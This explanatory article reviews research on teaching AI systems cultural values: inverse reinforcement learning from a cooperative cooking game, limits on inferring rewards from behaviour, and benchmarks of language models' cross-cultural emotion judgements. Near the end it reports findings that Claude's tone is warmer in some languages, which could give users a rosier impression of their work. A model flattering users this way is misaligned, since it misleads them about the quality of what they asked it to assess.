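In the first round, White participants shared an average of 0.14 onions per soup delivered, or about one for every seven soups, and Latino participants shared 0.24, or about one for every four. The difference was statistically significant.

Participants then played the second round on the harder side, where a randomly chosen half had a partner that passed them onions. In the third round, back on the easier side, those who had received help shared significantly more than they had in the first round, while the others shared about as much as before. The difference between the Latino and White groups was significant only in the first round. Sharing therefore depended partly on whether participants had just received help, which makes it uncertain evidence of a lasting cultural value.

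The stakes were also low. Participants earned a fixed fee, so they lost only time and points by giving away an onion. Oliveira and colleagues note that the difference between the groups might have changed if generosity had cost money.

Gender also complicates the comparison. Women made up 78 per cent of the White group but 52 per cent of the Latino group, and men shared more than women in the first round. The researchers describe the gender effect as twice the size of the group effect, though they still found the Latino participants significantly more generous as a group. The AI agents learned from each group's data without adjustment for gender, so some of the difference between the agents may come from the higher proportion of men in the Latino group.

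### What the agents learned

The researchers cut the training data, which came from the first round, into 2,958 short sequences, each starting when a participant picked up an onion and ending when the onion went into the pot or onto the bridge. Only 476 sequences, about 16 per cent, ended at the bridge.

The team used a small neural network, instead of a weighted sum, to turn 18 numbers describing the scene into a reward. These included the chef's position relative to the stove and the bridge, whether there was an onion on the bridge, and whether the other chef had one. The computer trained an agent to maximise the network's current rewards, compared the situations the agent reached with those people reached, and adjusted the network to reduce the difference. It repeated these steps many times.

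The team trained one reward function on the Latino data and one on the White data. For comparison, they trained a third only on sequences in which the participant shared the onion and a fourth only on sequences in which the participant cooked with it. They summarised each reward function with a **sharing ratio**:

sharing ratio = average reward per step when sharing an onion ÷ average reward per step when cooking with it

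If the steps towards the bridge earned 0.3 on average and the steps towards the pot earned 0.6, the ratio would be 0.5. A higher ratio means the reward function favours sharing more strongly. The fully altruistic agent had the highest ratio, followed by the Latino-trained agent, the White-trained agent and the non-altruistic agent. Even the non-altruistic agent scored above zero, because some features, such as holding an onion, earn rewards on both routes.

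The researchers also estimated how much individual features contributed. Onions in the participant's own pot had a high value in both groups' reward functions, as expected from the aim of the game. With that value set at 1, the other chef having an onion was worth 0.27 to the Latino-trained agent and 0.08 to the White-trained agent. That is more than a threefold difference, yet the Latino participants shared only 1.7 times as many onions per soup. The weights describe what would make each group's behaviour sensible, and their ratio doesn't measure how much more generous one group is.

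### Six rearranged kitchens

The team then applied the same reward functions to six new layouts without retraining. They moved the chef's starting position, the onions and the counters so that sharing took fewer steps than cooking in three layouts, more in two, and about the same number in one. The Latino-trained agent had the higher sharing ratio in all six. Both agents had relatively high ratios in the layouts where sharing was quick.

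A system that had memorised a route to the bridge would have failed when the bridge or the onions moved, so the result is reasonable evidence that the learned rewards work in new versions of a familiar task. However, people played only in the original kitchen, so there is no human behaviour in the new layouts to compare with the system's. If sharing took only two steps, perhaps everyone would share and the difference between the groups would disappear.

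The team also trained only one reward function per group. Training several on random halves of the same group would show how much two agents can differ by chance.

### From onions to money

In the second, more ambitious test of transfer, an agent had to decide at each of 100 steps whether to keep its money or give one unit to a poorer agent. The first agent started with 5 units and the poorer one with 2. Each paid an expense at every step, usually 1 unit but sometimes 2. Both occasionally received a salary, which was 5, 10 or 15 units for the first agent and 2 for the other.

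The agent earned 1 point at each step if it had any money left, plus a smaller reward if the other agent did. That smaller reward was 0.08 for the White-trained agent and 0.27 for the Latino-trained agent, the values learned in the kitchen. The researchers added a 1-point penalty for running out of money.

Suppose that, partway through, the agent has 8 units and the other has 1. At each step the agent makes its choice, then both pay an expense of 1, and neither receives a salary.

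| Step | Choice | Agent's money | Other's money | Reward, White-trained | Reward, Latino-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Donate | 8 → 6 | 1 → 1 | 1.08 | 1.27 |
| 2 | Donate | 6 → 4 | 1 → 1 | 1.08 | 1.27 |
| 3 | Donate | 4 → 2 | 1 → 1 | 1.08 | 1.27 |
| 4 | Donate | 2 → 0 | 1 → 1 | −0.92 | −0.73 |
| 4 (alternative) | Keep | 2 → 1 | 1 → 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Keeping the money earns 1 point at each of these steps, so donating earns slightly more until the fourth, when it would leave the agent with nothing. But an agent that plans ahead must also consider whether donating now could leave it without money before the next salary. An agent that runs out for one step loses 2 points, the missed reward plus the penalty. A donation that keeps the other agent solvent for one more step is therefore worth making if it raises the donor's own risk of running out by less than 4 percentage points for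 the White-trained agent, or about 13 for the Latino-trained one. This calculation ignores later effects, but it shows why the Latino-trained agent donates in more situations.

In simulations, the Latino-trained agent did donate more often, including when the researchers changed the length of the game and the odds of a larger expense. Both agents tended to give when they had plenty and the other player had run out.

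#### What the researchers supplied by hand

The researchers themselves decided which parts of the kitchen corresponded to which parts of the money problem. They treated onions and money as examples of "the resource", then mapped "other agent has onion" to "other agent has the resource" and "onions in pot" to "I have the resource". Most of what a person would need to do to apply the kitchen lesson to money is recognise that passing an onion and giving away money are both ways of sharing. The agents didn't have to recognise this. After the mapping, they differed only in their reward for the other agent having money, which was 0.08 or 0.27, so it is not surprising that the agent with the higher reward donated more.

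Other mappings were possible. The original features included "agent has onion", which seems closer to "I have the resource" than onions that are already cooking and can't be given away. Using it might have changed the balance between keeping and giving. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that hand-chosen features can introduce bias, and suggest that future agents learn general features from many tasks.

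They also suggest having Latino and White participants play the money game, to check whether the two groups differ as the agents predict. A study by Lee Cronk, which the paper cites, gives reason to doubt that they would. Maasai men in East Africa played a standard trust game differently when it was presented in terms of a local gift-giving tradition. If describing a game differently can change how people play it, a value estimated from what they do with onions may not apply to what they do with money.

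### What a group average gets wrong about individuals

The standard deviation of onions shared per soup was 0.28 in the Latino group and 0.21 in the White group, so individuals within each group differed far more than the 0.10 between the two averages. Oliveira and colleagues don't calculate how far the groups overlap, but their figures allow an estimate. (The calculations that follow are not theirs.)

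If both sets of scores followed bell curves, the curves would share about 80 per cent of their area. The chance that a randomly chosen Latino participant shared more than a randomly chosen White participant depends on the difference in averages divided by the combined spread:

0.10 / √(0.28² + 0.21²) = 0.10 / 0.35 ≈ 0.29

If the scores followed bell curves, this would correspond to a probability of about 61 per cent, where 50 would mean no difference. They can't do so exactly, because nobody can share fewer than zero onions, and a single onion makes a large difference to the score of someone who delivers only a few soups. Group membership accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in sharing, a measure that doesn't depend on the shape of the curves.

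An agent that expected every Latino participant to share 0.24 onions per soup would typically be wrong by about 0.28. It would expect help from people who gave none and underestimate the most generous. Using each group's average instead of a single average for everyone would reduce the typical error by only about 2 per cent. The average may not describe a common way of playing, since a group in which most people share nothing and a few share a lot can have the same average as one in which everyone shares a little.

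Rajesh Rao, the study's senior author, suggests in the University of Washington's account of the work that a company could fine-tune a model to a culture's values before releasing it there. That might help with customs that nearly everyone in the culture follows. For a trait that varies as much as generosity did in the study, a model would do better to learn from the person it is dealing with.

Another option is to learn the groups from the data. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) warns that a single set of values can misrepresent a society's diversity. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues developed a method that groups people by their choices. People compare two courses of action, both overall and on each value separately. From their answers,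 the method learns one shared meaning for each value and several sets of weights, then assigns each person to the set that fits best. In the kitchen, for example, everyone might agree that passing an onion is kind and that cooking is productive, while one group gives kindness more weight.

So far, the team has tested the method on artificial societies. The method also assumes that people nearly agree on what each value means, which may be true within a society but is a less safe assumption between cultures. Praise that an American means as kindness can embarrass a Dutch person, so they may disagree about which of two actions is kinder as well as how much kindness matters.

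### Why behaviour doesn't settle what people value

Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they recorded what participants did, but not what participants believed or intended. A participant who never passes an onion may care only about winning, but she may also have missed the call for help or suspected that the other chef was a bot. Or she may come from a family in which unrequested help implies incompetence, and may not have recognised an exclamation mark as a request.

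Ng and Russell identified a basic form of this problem in 2000 and called it degeneracy. For any behaviour, many reward functions would make it the best choice. One gives zero reward for everything, so all behaviours do equally well. Even the dumpling example has this problem, since weights of 11.4 and 10 fit as well as 1.4 and 0.

Different reward functions can produce the same behaviour. If each spot in the kitchen carried a number of points, which the chef gained on arriving and lost on leaving, the gains and losses would cancel out over time and the best way to play would stay the same. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) proves that, under standard assumptions, behaviour can reveal a reward function except for changes of this kind. An agent may therefore appear to value standing near the bridge when that value has no effect on what it does. Reward functions that produce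 identical behaviour can also have different sharing ratios, so the ratio is an imperfect measure of how much anyone values sharing.

This matters little if the aim is only to reproduce what people do. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) points out that an imitator doesn't need the true rewards, but someone trying to understand a person's motives does need them. Applying what was learned to a new situation also takes more than imitation. Someone who helps because it is quick and someone who helps out of duty may behave identically until the bridge is further away and helping takes longer.

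#### When people make mistakes

The problem is worse if people don't always act on their values. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide behaviour into a reward function, which describes what someone wants, and a planner, which covers everything that turns those wants into action, including habits, biases and mistakes. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

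A player who keeps all her onions could be selfish and competent, or generous and so incompetent that she always does the opposite of what she wants. The second explanation fits the evidence perfectly, though it sounds absurd. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because reversing both the wants and the planning adds almost nothing to the length of the description. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation most people would accept is more complicated than some of the absurd ones, since it has to include the odd details of human bias.

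That last argument is the weakest part of their case, and they present it as a conjecture with mostly qualitative support. The true explanation of human behaviour may be complicated and still be the simplest one that fits. Similar reasoning would suggest that physicists can't use simplicity to separate the laws of nature from the universe's initial conditions, which few physicists would accept. The reversed explanation is a stronger challenge because it needs no assumption about how complicated people are.

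People often agree when they judge each other's motives. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a sensible way to get it. They call these normative assumptions and argue that nobody can derive them from observation alone. They also cite evidence that such judgements vary, including a 1984 study by Joan Miller in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

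To interpret what people do, a machine that is meant to learn a culture by watching it needs assumptions about their motives, and these may be part of the culture it is trying to learn. Language models may be able to supply some of these assumptions, since they have been trained on many people's written explanations of behaviour. But models that underestimate how much norms differ between societies could supply the wrong ones.

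### Ways to narrow down the explanations

Watching the same people in different circumstances removes some of the ambiguity. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show that, if people follow a particular model of imperfect choice, their behaviour in sufficiently different environments can reveal their rewards. Having people play in the six new kitchens would have helped with this. If a group kept sharing when the bridge was far away, researchers would have better evidence that it valued helping and didn't help only when it was convenient.

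Observing people in different environments doesn't solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because a generous person who always does the opposite of what she wants will do so in every environment. To solve it, researchers need a reasonably accurate model of how people make decisions. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) describes a way to estimate from behaviour which parts of a scene people tend to overlook. In principle, this could distinguish a player who ignored a call for help from one who didn't notice it. But Skalse and Abate argue that every model of human behaviour will contain errors, and cite experiments in which wrong models led to large errors in the inferred rewards.

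Missing features cause a similar problem. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* warns that a learned reward can absorb beliefs and constraints that the model leaves out. If some players shared because they thought someone was watching, and the reward function had no feature for being watched, their sharing might show up in the learned reward as concern for the other chef.

Economists have the same difficulty when they infer preferences from purchases and career choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that when the reward is known in advance, as when a player is trying to win a game, a researcher can work out the player's beliefs. Someone observing an unfamiliar custom may know neither the reward nor the beliefs of the people who practise it.

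A system can also intervene and watch how people respond. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) shows mathematically that passive observation sometimes can't separate a person's biases from the effects of an unknown environment, but that well-chosen interventions can. In the kitchen, the bot could call for help more loudly, or offer an onion first, and see what the participant does. So far the evidence for this method comes from simulations, and real people may change their behaviour when they realise a system is testing them.

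A machine could also learn from what people say they value, and reward models are usually trained on stated preferences. But customs are often hard to put into words, which was the original reason for watching people.

Systems built on language models seem to learn little from watching people follow rules. *NormGym* (2026) placed such agents in simulated social settings whose norms they had to discover. Their stated beliefs about the norms improved most after they broke one themselves, less after they saw another agent break one, and hardly at all after they saw agents comply. They did most of their learning early, then kept breaking norms without learning much more. By contrast, Andrew Meltzoff, a psychologist who worked on the onion experiment, says in the University of Washington's account that children's values are more "caught" than "taught". Compliance is weak evidence of a norm, since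 someone who stays quiet in a library may be obeying a rule or may have nothing to say, but most of the behaviour that can be observed in everyday life is compliant.

### Learning a group's prejudices

A method that treats common behaviour as evidence of good behaviour will learn a group's bad habits as readily as its good ones. Suppose the shopkeepers in a town serve customers with foreign accents last. Inverse reinforcement learning would infer that the shopkeepers value those customers' time less, and an agent trained on their behaviour would make those customers wait too. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge this risk and cite research in which children picked up biases against groups by watching adults' body language.

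Values are hard to infer, which makes this worse. Some of the shopkeepers may dislike the custom but fear losing their regular customers. Others may never have noticed it. Unless the system can distinguish a practice people endorse from one they merely go along with, it may uphold a custom most residents would be glad to drop.

Oliveira and colleagues suggest filtering what the system learns from and what it does, to prevent discriminatory or illegal behaviour. They also argue that a reward function with named features is easier to inspect than a large neural network. An inspector could spot a negative weight on "foreign accent", but the same prejudice could work through a feature that looks harmless, such as the customer's neighbourhood or whether the shopkeeper knows their name.

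A filter also has to reflect someone's view of which customs are acceptable. The law settles some cases, but many practices are legal yet disputed even within the group, such as guests speaking to the men of a household first. A system that watched the household would learn that guests do this, but not whether the women mind.

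## Do emotional judgements carry over to other languages and cultures?

Language models usually judge the emotions of English speakers more accurately than those of other groups. Telling a model which group's feelings to predict, or questioning it in that group's language, doesn't reliably close the gap, but further training on the group's own answers helps considerably. Some tests make the problem look worse than it probably is in everyday use. One of the clearest errors concerns white Americans, even though they are well represented in the text that models learn from.

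### One situation, seven sets of answers

The white-lantern example comes from CEDAR, a test by Dai and colleagues. It has 1,166 text items and 400 items with pictures in each of seven languages, for a total of 10,962. The task in each item is to choose which of 14 emotions someone would feel. The items are the same in every language apart from translation, but the correct answers can differ. For an item in which "you" enjoy a meal of spicy rice and soup with pork, the correct answer is disgust in Arabic and contentment in the other six languages.

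The team tested 17 models, most of them from 2024 and 2025. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest average scores on both text (47.3 per cent) and pictures (41.1 per cent). Guessing would score about 7 per cent. The table gives text scores for four of the models. The last row gives the score for always choosing a language's most common answer, calculated from the published counts of correct answers.

| Text accuracy (%) | Arabic | Chinese | English | Hindi | Japanese | Spanish | Swahili |
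|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51 | 43 | 58 | 51 | 36 | 53 | 46 |
| GPT-4o | 47 | 40 | 54 | 47 | 43 | 45 | 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 | 48 | 62 | 44 | 30 | 34 | 38 |
| Qwen3-Omni-Flash | 38 | 37 | 52 | 44 | 29 | 47 | 10 |
| Always the commonest answer | 22 | 21 | 23 | 17 | 28 | 22 | 18 |

On the Japanese items, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored barely higher than a program that always answers "embarrassment". Embarrassment is the correct answer for 28 per cent of the Japanese items but only 14 per cent of the English ones. Across the seven languages, all 17 models chose embarrassment less often than people did, and they tended to choose intense emotions, such as amusement and anger, too often. This bias lowers scores most in Japanese, so the low Japanese scores partly reflect a general bias rather than a lack of knowledge about Japan.

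### What a score of 47 per cent means

The way Dai and colleagues chose the items makes the scores hard to interpret. They started with about 42,000 short scenes and had three models label each one while playing native speakers of the different languages. They kept scenes on which the models mostly agreed within a language but disagreed across languages. From each group of similar scenes, they picked the one with the largest differences. Native speakers supplied the correct answers only after this selection.

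The selection removed ordinary cases, such as a scene that all three models labelled "sadness" in every language. It also made the test harder for models because, if native speakers of all seven languages agreed about a scene, the models' provisional labels must have been wrong in at least one language. Otherwise the scene would have been removed. The selection also removed any scene that speakers of different languages judge differently but models label the same way, which may be where models are most seriously mistaken. A score of 47 per cent therefore doesn't mean that models misjudge half of everyday situations.

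The prompts also didn't specify whose feelings the models should predict. The team had removed countries and nationalities from the scenes, and the final prompts didn't tell models to answer as native speakers. A Japanese prompt, for example, was only a question in Japanese about which emotion fitted best. A model might therefore have answered without using what it had learned about how most Japanese people would feel.

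The paper gives no accuracy score for people. The closest measure comes from a check in which two more native speakers per language relabelled 100 text items and 70 picture items. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, their average agreement score ranged from 0.65 in Hindi to 0.81 in English for text, and from 0.58 in Swahili to 0.72 in Hindi for pictures. These scores measure agreement rather than accuracy, but they suggest native speakers would do much better than the models without coming close to 100 per cent.

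Annotators also often disagreed, and about four-fifths of the text items had a second answer that Dai and colleagues considered valid. When they accepted either of the two most common answers on these items, GPT-4o scored 0.76 in English and between 0.58 and 0.68 in the other languages, on a similar scale. Allowing for disagreement therefore doesn't remove the gap between English and the rest.

### Training on people's reactions to art

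In *ArtECulture*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether training can narrow the gap. They collected the reactions of English, Chinese and Arabic speakers to 6,792 artworks. The three groups had the same majority answer for only 13.6 per cent of the artworks. For example, a picture of a solitary figure watching the moon suggested loneliness to Chinese speakers, who mostly chose sadness, while English and Arabic speakers mostly chose contentment.

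Part of that difference is probably chance. Each group gave only four or five answers per artwork on average, and the majority answer received between 70 and 76 per cent of them. Different viewers would sometimes have produced a different majority.

Sixteen models took the test, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The best, Gemini 3.5 Flash, matched the majority answer 49.9 per cent of the time. Every model did best at predicting English speakers' answers, and all but one did worst at predicting Arabic speakers'.

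Chen and colleagues then tried two remedies. One was to fine-tune the model on the three groups' answers, and the other was to leave the model unchanged but add notes to the prompt about how each culture tends to react to things in the picture, such as a full moon or a crane. The table shows results for one model, Qwen3.6-27B, on new artworks and on CEDAR's picture items, which differ from the training examples in style and question format.

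| Accuracy of Qwen3.6-27B (%) | English | Chinese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artworks, original model | 57.6 | 38.7 | 38.0 |
| Artworks, with cultural notes | 58.8 | 63.9 | 44.2 |
| Artworks, fine-tuned | 67.2 | 76.9 | 61.6 |
| CEDAR pictures, original model | 44.5 | 13.8 | 27.8 |
| CEDAR pictures, with cultural notes | 37.5 | 23.3 | 36.3 |
| CEDAR pictures, fine-tuned | 49.8 | 39.3 | 38.5 |

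On the artworks, the fine-tuned model came close to the level of an individual viewer. A typical English, Chinese or Arabic speaker gave their own group's majority answer 71, 76 and 70 per cent of the time. These figures slightly overstate human performance, because each viewer's answer helped to decide the majority. After the same training, all 11 open models scored between 66 and 69 per cent overall, up from between 33 and 49. The remaining errors may therefore come more from disagreement among viewers than from the models.

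#### Did the model learn about cultures?

Chen and colleagues take the improvement on CEDAR as evidence that fine-tuning taught the model transferable knowledge about cultures. It probably did, but some of the improvement may have a simpler cause. The original model scored 13.8 per cent on the Chinese pictures, about half what it would have scored by always answering "contentment", so it must have strongly favoured the wrong labels. Training that made it choose "contentment" more often would raise its score even if the model learned nothing about China.

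An experiment with the cultural notes helps separate the two effects. The model's overall score on the artworks rose from 44.8 per cent to 49.4 with notes about randomly chosen things, to 50.1 with notes about the right things but the wrong culture, and to 55.6 with the correct notes. Roughly half of the improvement from the correct notes therefore depended on having the right culture. Nobody has run a similar check on the fine-tuned model.

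Fine-tuning also made the model worse at explaining its answers. Explanations from the open models shrank from about 30 words to 15 on average and became generic. One, about a Chinese ink painting, praised the detail of its rocks and trees. Native speakers preferred the explanations from before fine-tuning in 59 per cent of comparisons in English, 76 per cent in Chinese and 68 per cent in Arabic. The cultural notes improved predictions less than fine-tuning did, but left the explanations as good or better.

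### Playing a member of a group

Persona prompting takes much less work than fine-tuning, since it only requires telling the model whom to imitate. Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested persona prompting in *Expressing Social Emotions* by giving models a questionnaire that people had already answered.

The questionnaire comes from *Emotionally expressive interdependence in Latin America*, a study by the psychologist Cristina Salvador and colleagues. In its first part, 598 people in the United States, Mexico and Chile rated how strongly they would express various emotions in four situations, such as doing well in an exam or hearing that something bad had happened to a friend. Some of the emotions are **socially engaging**, which means that they tie people together. These include friendly feelings, closeness, guilt and shame. Others are **socially disengaging** and assert the individual,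 such as pride, self-esteem, anger and frustration. (One table in Bhattacharyya and colleagues' paper swaps anger and guilt, but the paper's text and the original study both count guilt as engaging.)

Latin Americans expressed engaging emotions more strongly than disengaging ones, and European Americans did the reverse. Bhattacharyya and colleagues had six models answer as members of each group, 190 times per question. The models included GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1, all since superseded. In all six models' answers, both groups expressed engaging emotions more strongly than disengaging ones. In five models' answers, European Americans also expressed engaging emotions more strongly than Latin Americans did.

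The models reproduced some broad patterns, such as people expressing positive emotions more strongly than negative ones. But they were wrong about white Americans in an unexpected direction, since the stereotype of the self-assertive American would have given the right answer.

Cultures that psychologists classify as similar can differ in which emotions people express. Latin American and Japanese cultures are both described as interdependent, meaning that people define themselves largely through their relationships. *Emotional expression is about fostering connections, not asserting individuality* (University of Michigan, 2023) reports that in the second part of the human study, which had about 550 participants, Colombians readily expressed warm feelings towards others. Japanese participants expressed less emotion overall, but more guilt and shame. A persona based on a general idea of "collectivist"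 culture would misrepresent at least one of these groups.

#### Reading events from other countries

Turdubaeva and Lee (2026), in *Dual Perspectives in Emotion Attribution*, varied the nationality of the persona separately from that of the person whose feelings were being judged. They used 5,250 descriptions of emotional events, 350 from each of 15 countries, which students had written for a survey in the 1990s. Six models judged every event 15 times, each time playing someone from a different country. An answer counted as correct if it matched the emotion the writer had reported.

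The persona made little difference to GPT-4o's average accuracy, which was between 72 and 75 per cent whichever nationality it played. Average accuracy varied far more with the writer's country, from 62 per cent for events from China to 80 per cent for events from Austria and Malawi. GPT-4o scored somewhat higher, 67 per cent, on the Chinese events when it played a Chinese person, but matching the persona to the writer's country gave no consistent advantage across other models and countries.

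This doesn't necessarily mean that the models ignored their personas, because they were asked what the persona would feel but scored on what the writer had felt. If a Chinese student felt ashamed after an argument and most Brazilians would have felt angry, a model that played a Brazilian perfectly would answer "anger" and be marked wrong. The Chinese events may also have been harder for reasons unrelated to culture, since the descriptions were in English translation and some may have been shorter or vaguer than others.

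### Too little variety

Real people who share a nationality answer the same question in many different ways. Bhattacharyya and colleagues measured this variety by calculating how many points of the six-point scale a set of answers effectively uses:

effective number of ratings = exp(−Σ p ln p)

Here p is the share of answers at each rating, and the sum runs over all the ratings used. The result is 1 if everyone answers 5, 2 if half answer 5 and half answer 6, and 6 if the answers are spread evenly over the whole scale. The American participants averaged 4.9 on this measure, while the models playing them averaged 2.8. For both Mexico and Chile, people averaged 5.3 and the models between 3.2 and 3.3.

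The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because about 200 different people answered in each country, whereas each model played the same person 190 times. A real person's answers would probably not vary much either if they were asked the same question 190 times. A fairer test would vary the age, occupation and temperament of the person the model plays.

The finding still matters to anyone who uses a model in place of survey participants, because nearly identical answers hide the disagreement that a survey is meant to measure. Making the models' word choices more random didn't make most models' answers more varied. It did make Qwen's more varied, but also less like people's. On average, the models' ratings correlated more strongly with other models' ratings (0.72) than with people's (0.47), so agreement between several models is weak evidence that they are right about a culture.

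### The format of the question can change the result

In Bhattacharyya and colleagues' original questionnaire, models rated each emotion separately, and the researchers compared the totals for the two groups. The researchers also changed some of the questions so that models chose directly which of two people, one Latin American and one European American, would express an emotion more strongly.

In the human study, Latin Americans were more expressive overall. None of the six models gave the same result with separate ratings as with direct choices. With separate ratings, only Mistral and Qwen reproduced the human finding. With direct choices, those two picked the European American more often, Qwen almost every time, while the other four models picked the Latin American more often.

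The error about engaging emotions was more stable, since five of the six models still portrayed European Americans as favouring them. But three of the six were now within five percentage points of an even split. Two researchers who each used only one of the formats might have reached opposite conclusions about what these models know. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan et al., 2025) likewise found that a model's measured alignment with a culture shifts with the format of the questions.

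Scoring rules can also mislead. *Do Large Language Models Truly Understand Cross-cultural Differences?* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents SAGE, a test with 4,530 items in Chinese and Spanish about concepts that don't translate neatly. For example, the Chinese idea of *yuan* differs from the Spanish *destino* (destiny). Without extra help, GPT-4o had the best average, 41 per cent in Chinese, and the weakest model averaged 4 per cent.

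That lowest score can't measure cultural knowledge alone. A fifth of the items are true-or-false questions, so guessing on those would get about a tenth of the test right. Missing answers count as wrong in SAGE, and the weakest model probably often failed to answer in the required form. The scores of the better models are more informative, though all of them are now old.

### Does it help to ask in the group's own language?

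In CEDAR, Gemma3-27B, an open model from Google, seemed to draw less on Japanese customs when prompted in Japanese than in English. It scored 30.5 per cent on the Japanese picture items with a Japanese prompt and 44.1 per cent with an English one. Dai and colleagues suggest that a Japanese prompt may strengthen stereotypes about Japan, or that the model reasons in English.

Neither suggestion easily explains another of their results, that Gemma scored 39.3 per cent on the same items with an Arabic prompt. An Arabic prompt is unlikely to give a model better access to knowledge about Japan. The problem may be the Japanese prompt itself. It contains the list of emotions, so changing its language also changes the words the model chooses from. The list's Japanese word for embarrassment, *hazukashisa*, also covers shyness and shame, and other words on the list may match their English counterparts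 no better.

ArtECulture separates language from culture more cleanly, because its prompts name the culture whose reaction the model should predict. The table shows Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy for each combination of language and culture.

| Language of the prompt | English speakers' reactions | Chinese speakers' reactions | Arabic speakers' reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 57.6% | 49.6% | 37.9% |
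| Chinese | 49.0% | 38.7% | 30.0% |
| Arabic | 48.5% | 36.4% | 38.0% |

The model predicted Chinese speakers' reactions 11 points better when the prompt was in English than when it was in Chinese. For Arabic speakers' reactions, English and Arabic prompts worked equally well. The model predicted English speakers' reactions best whatever the language of the prompt, so prompt language can't explain the whole gap between cultures.

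Bhattacharyya and colleagues found something similar with Spanish. In their main experiment, the Mexican and Chilean personas answered in Spanish and the American one in English. When all the personas answered in English, all six models matched the human results better overall. The researchers suggest that the models' knowledge of Latin America is more accessible in English. The improvement could also have come from removing a distortion, since a model may tend to give higher ratings in one language than in the other. This would skew any comparison between a Spanish-speaking and an English-speaking persona, but not between two personas using the same language.

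The evidence on Spanish is also mixed. CULEMO, an earlier test by Belay and colleagues (2025) with 2,400 text items in six languages, compared English and Spanish questions about Mexico. Bhattacharyya and colleagues note that their own result may conflict with CULEMO's findings.

### Why models do best with English speakers

A shortage of text probably explains some models' errors, but not all of them. Qwen3-Omni-Flash scored 10 per cent on CEDAR's Swahili items, less than it would have scored by always answering "happiness". But GPT-4o scored higher in Swahili (50 per cent) than in Japanese (43) or Chinese (40), which both have far more text. Models also misjudge white Americans, which a shortage of text can't explain.

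Perhaps the amount of text about a culture matters less than who wrote it and for whom. A model can learn from English travel guides that people in Japan value modesty, but not which small events would embarrass them. The cultural notes in ArtECulture fit this idea, because they helped most with Chinese speakers' reactions and barely helped with English speakers'. The model seems to have lacked specific information that a few sentences could supply.

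However, models don't always do better in English. All nine models that took FACET, a test in Chinese and English, were more accurate in Chinese. In SAGE, models did better in Chinese than in Spanish, even though Spanish is closer to English and has a vast literature. DeepSeek-R1, for example, averaged 40 per cent in Chinese and 25 per cent in Spanish. In both tests, the way researchers wrote and translated the items may matter more than anything the models learned, so differences between languages on a single test are weak evidence about what a model knows. The English advantage is more convincing in ArtECulture, because every model did better in English and the pictures needed no translation.

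Bhattacharyya and colleagues offer a different explanation for the error about white Americans. People tend to like friendliness, so preference training may lead a model to give its own agreeable manner to any persona it plays, especially an English-speaking American. In support of this idea, the models exaggerated positive engaging emotions, such as closeness, more than negative ones, such as guilt.

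CEDAR provides some evidence against a general tilt towards pleasantness. On its text items, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose anger 2.8 times as often as people did, and most models chose contentment too rarely. But CEDAR covers what someone feels, while the questionnaire covers what someone would express to friends and family, which depends on display rules. Preference training might teach a model to be friendly in company without changing its estimate of what people privately feel. Neither study compared the same model before and after that training.

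### Is Claude warmer in Hindi?

In ordinary use, people rarely ask a model to predict a group's emotions. They write in their own language and get a reply with a certain tone. In July 2026, several reports described Claude as warmer in some languages than in others. These reports drew on Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, which covers 309,815 conversations in 20 languages with three versions of Claude.

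Claude itself labelled which of 339 values, such as encouragement, accuracy or brevity, appeared in each reply. The researchers then looked for values that tended to appear together. One pattern they found was a scale from warmth to rigour. Replies at the warm end contained more affirmation, humour and polite language, while those at the rigorous end more often challenged assumptions and corrected details. Claude's replies were warmest in Hindi and Arabic and most rigorous in English and Russian.

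People who write in Hindi might ask for different things, so the researchers controlled for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed. This makes it more likely that the language changed Claude's behaviour. But a Claude model did the labelling. If it classifies ordinary Hindi politeness as warmth, some of the difference comes from the measurement.

Anthropic doesn't know what causes the differences or how many of them are desirable. A warmer tone may be good manners in Hindi, but it could also mislead. In the company's example, two people ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and come away with different impressions of how good it is. The researchers didn't ask users what they wanted or whether the tone seemed right to them.

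#### A language is not a culture

Claude's tone varies between languages, but models' answers to questions about values may vary much less. The Argument, an online magazine, asked models survey questions in six languages. In all six, the models strongly disagreed that a son's education should take priority over a daughter's or that men make better leaders, whereas many people around the world would agree. *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity* (Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2026) compared one model's moral judgements in several languages with the results of large international surveys. The model's answers varied with the language, but they didn't preserve the moral differences between countries.

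A user's language doesn't reliably indicate their culture. Chen and colleagues counted anyone whose first language was Arabic as a member of Arabic culture, but about 74 per cent of their Arabic-speaking annotators lived in Egypt. Their English speakers lived mostly in the United Kingdom, so we can't tell from their test whether a model understands Moroccans or Americans. If Claude adjusts its tone to the language of the conversation, an Indian engineer will tend to get more rigorous replies in English and may get warmer ones after switching to Hindi.

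Even within one country, the most common answer can be wrong for a large minority. A model could reasonably predict that most Egyptians would be disgusted by a dish with pork, because most are Muslim and Islam forbids pork. But Egypt also has millions of Christians, whose religion does not forbid it. One sentence about a person's religion would help a model predict this reaction more than the language they write in.

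## Can preference training teach a culture's manners?

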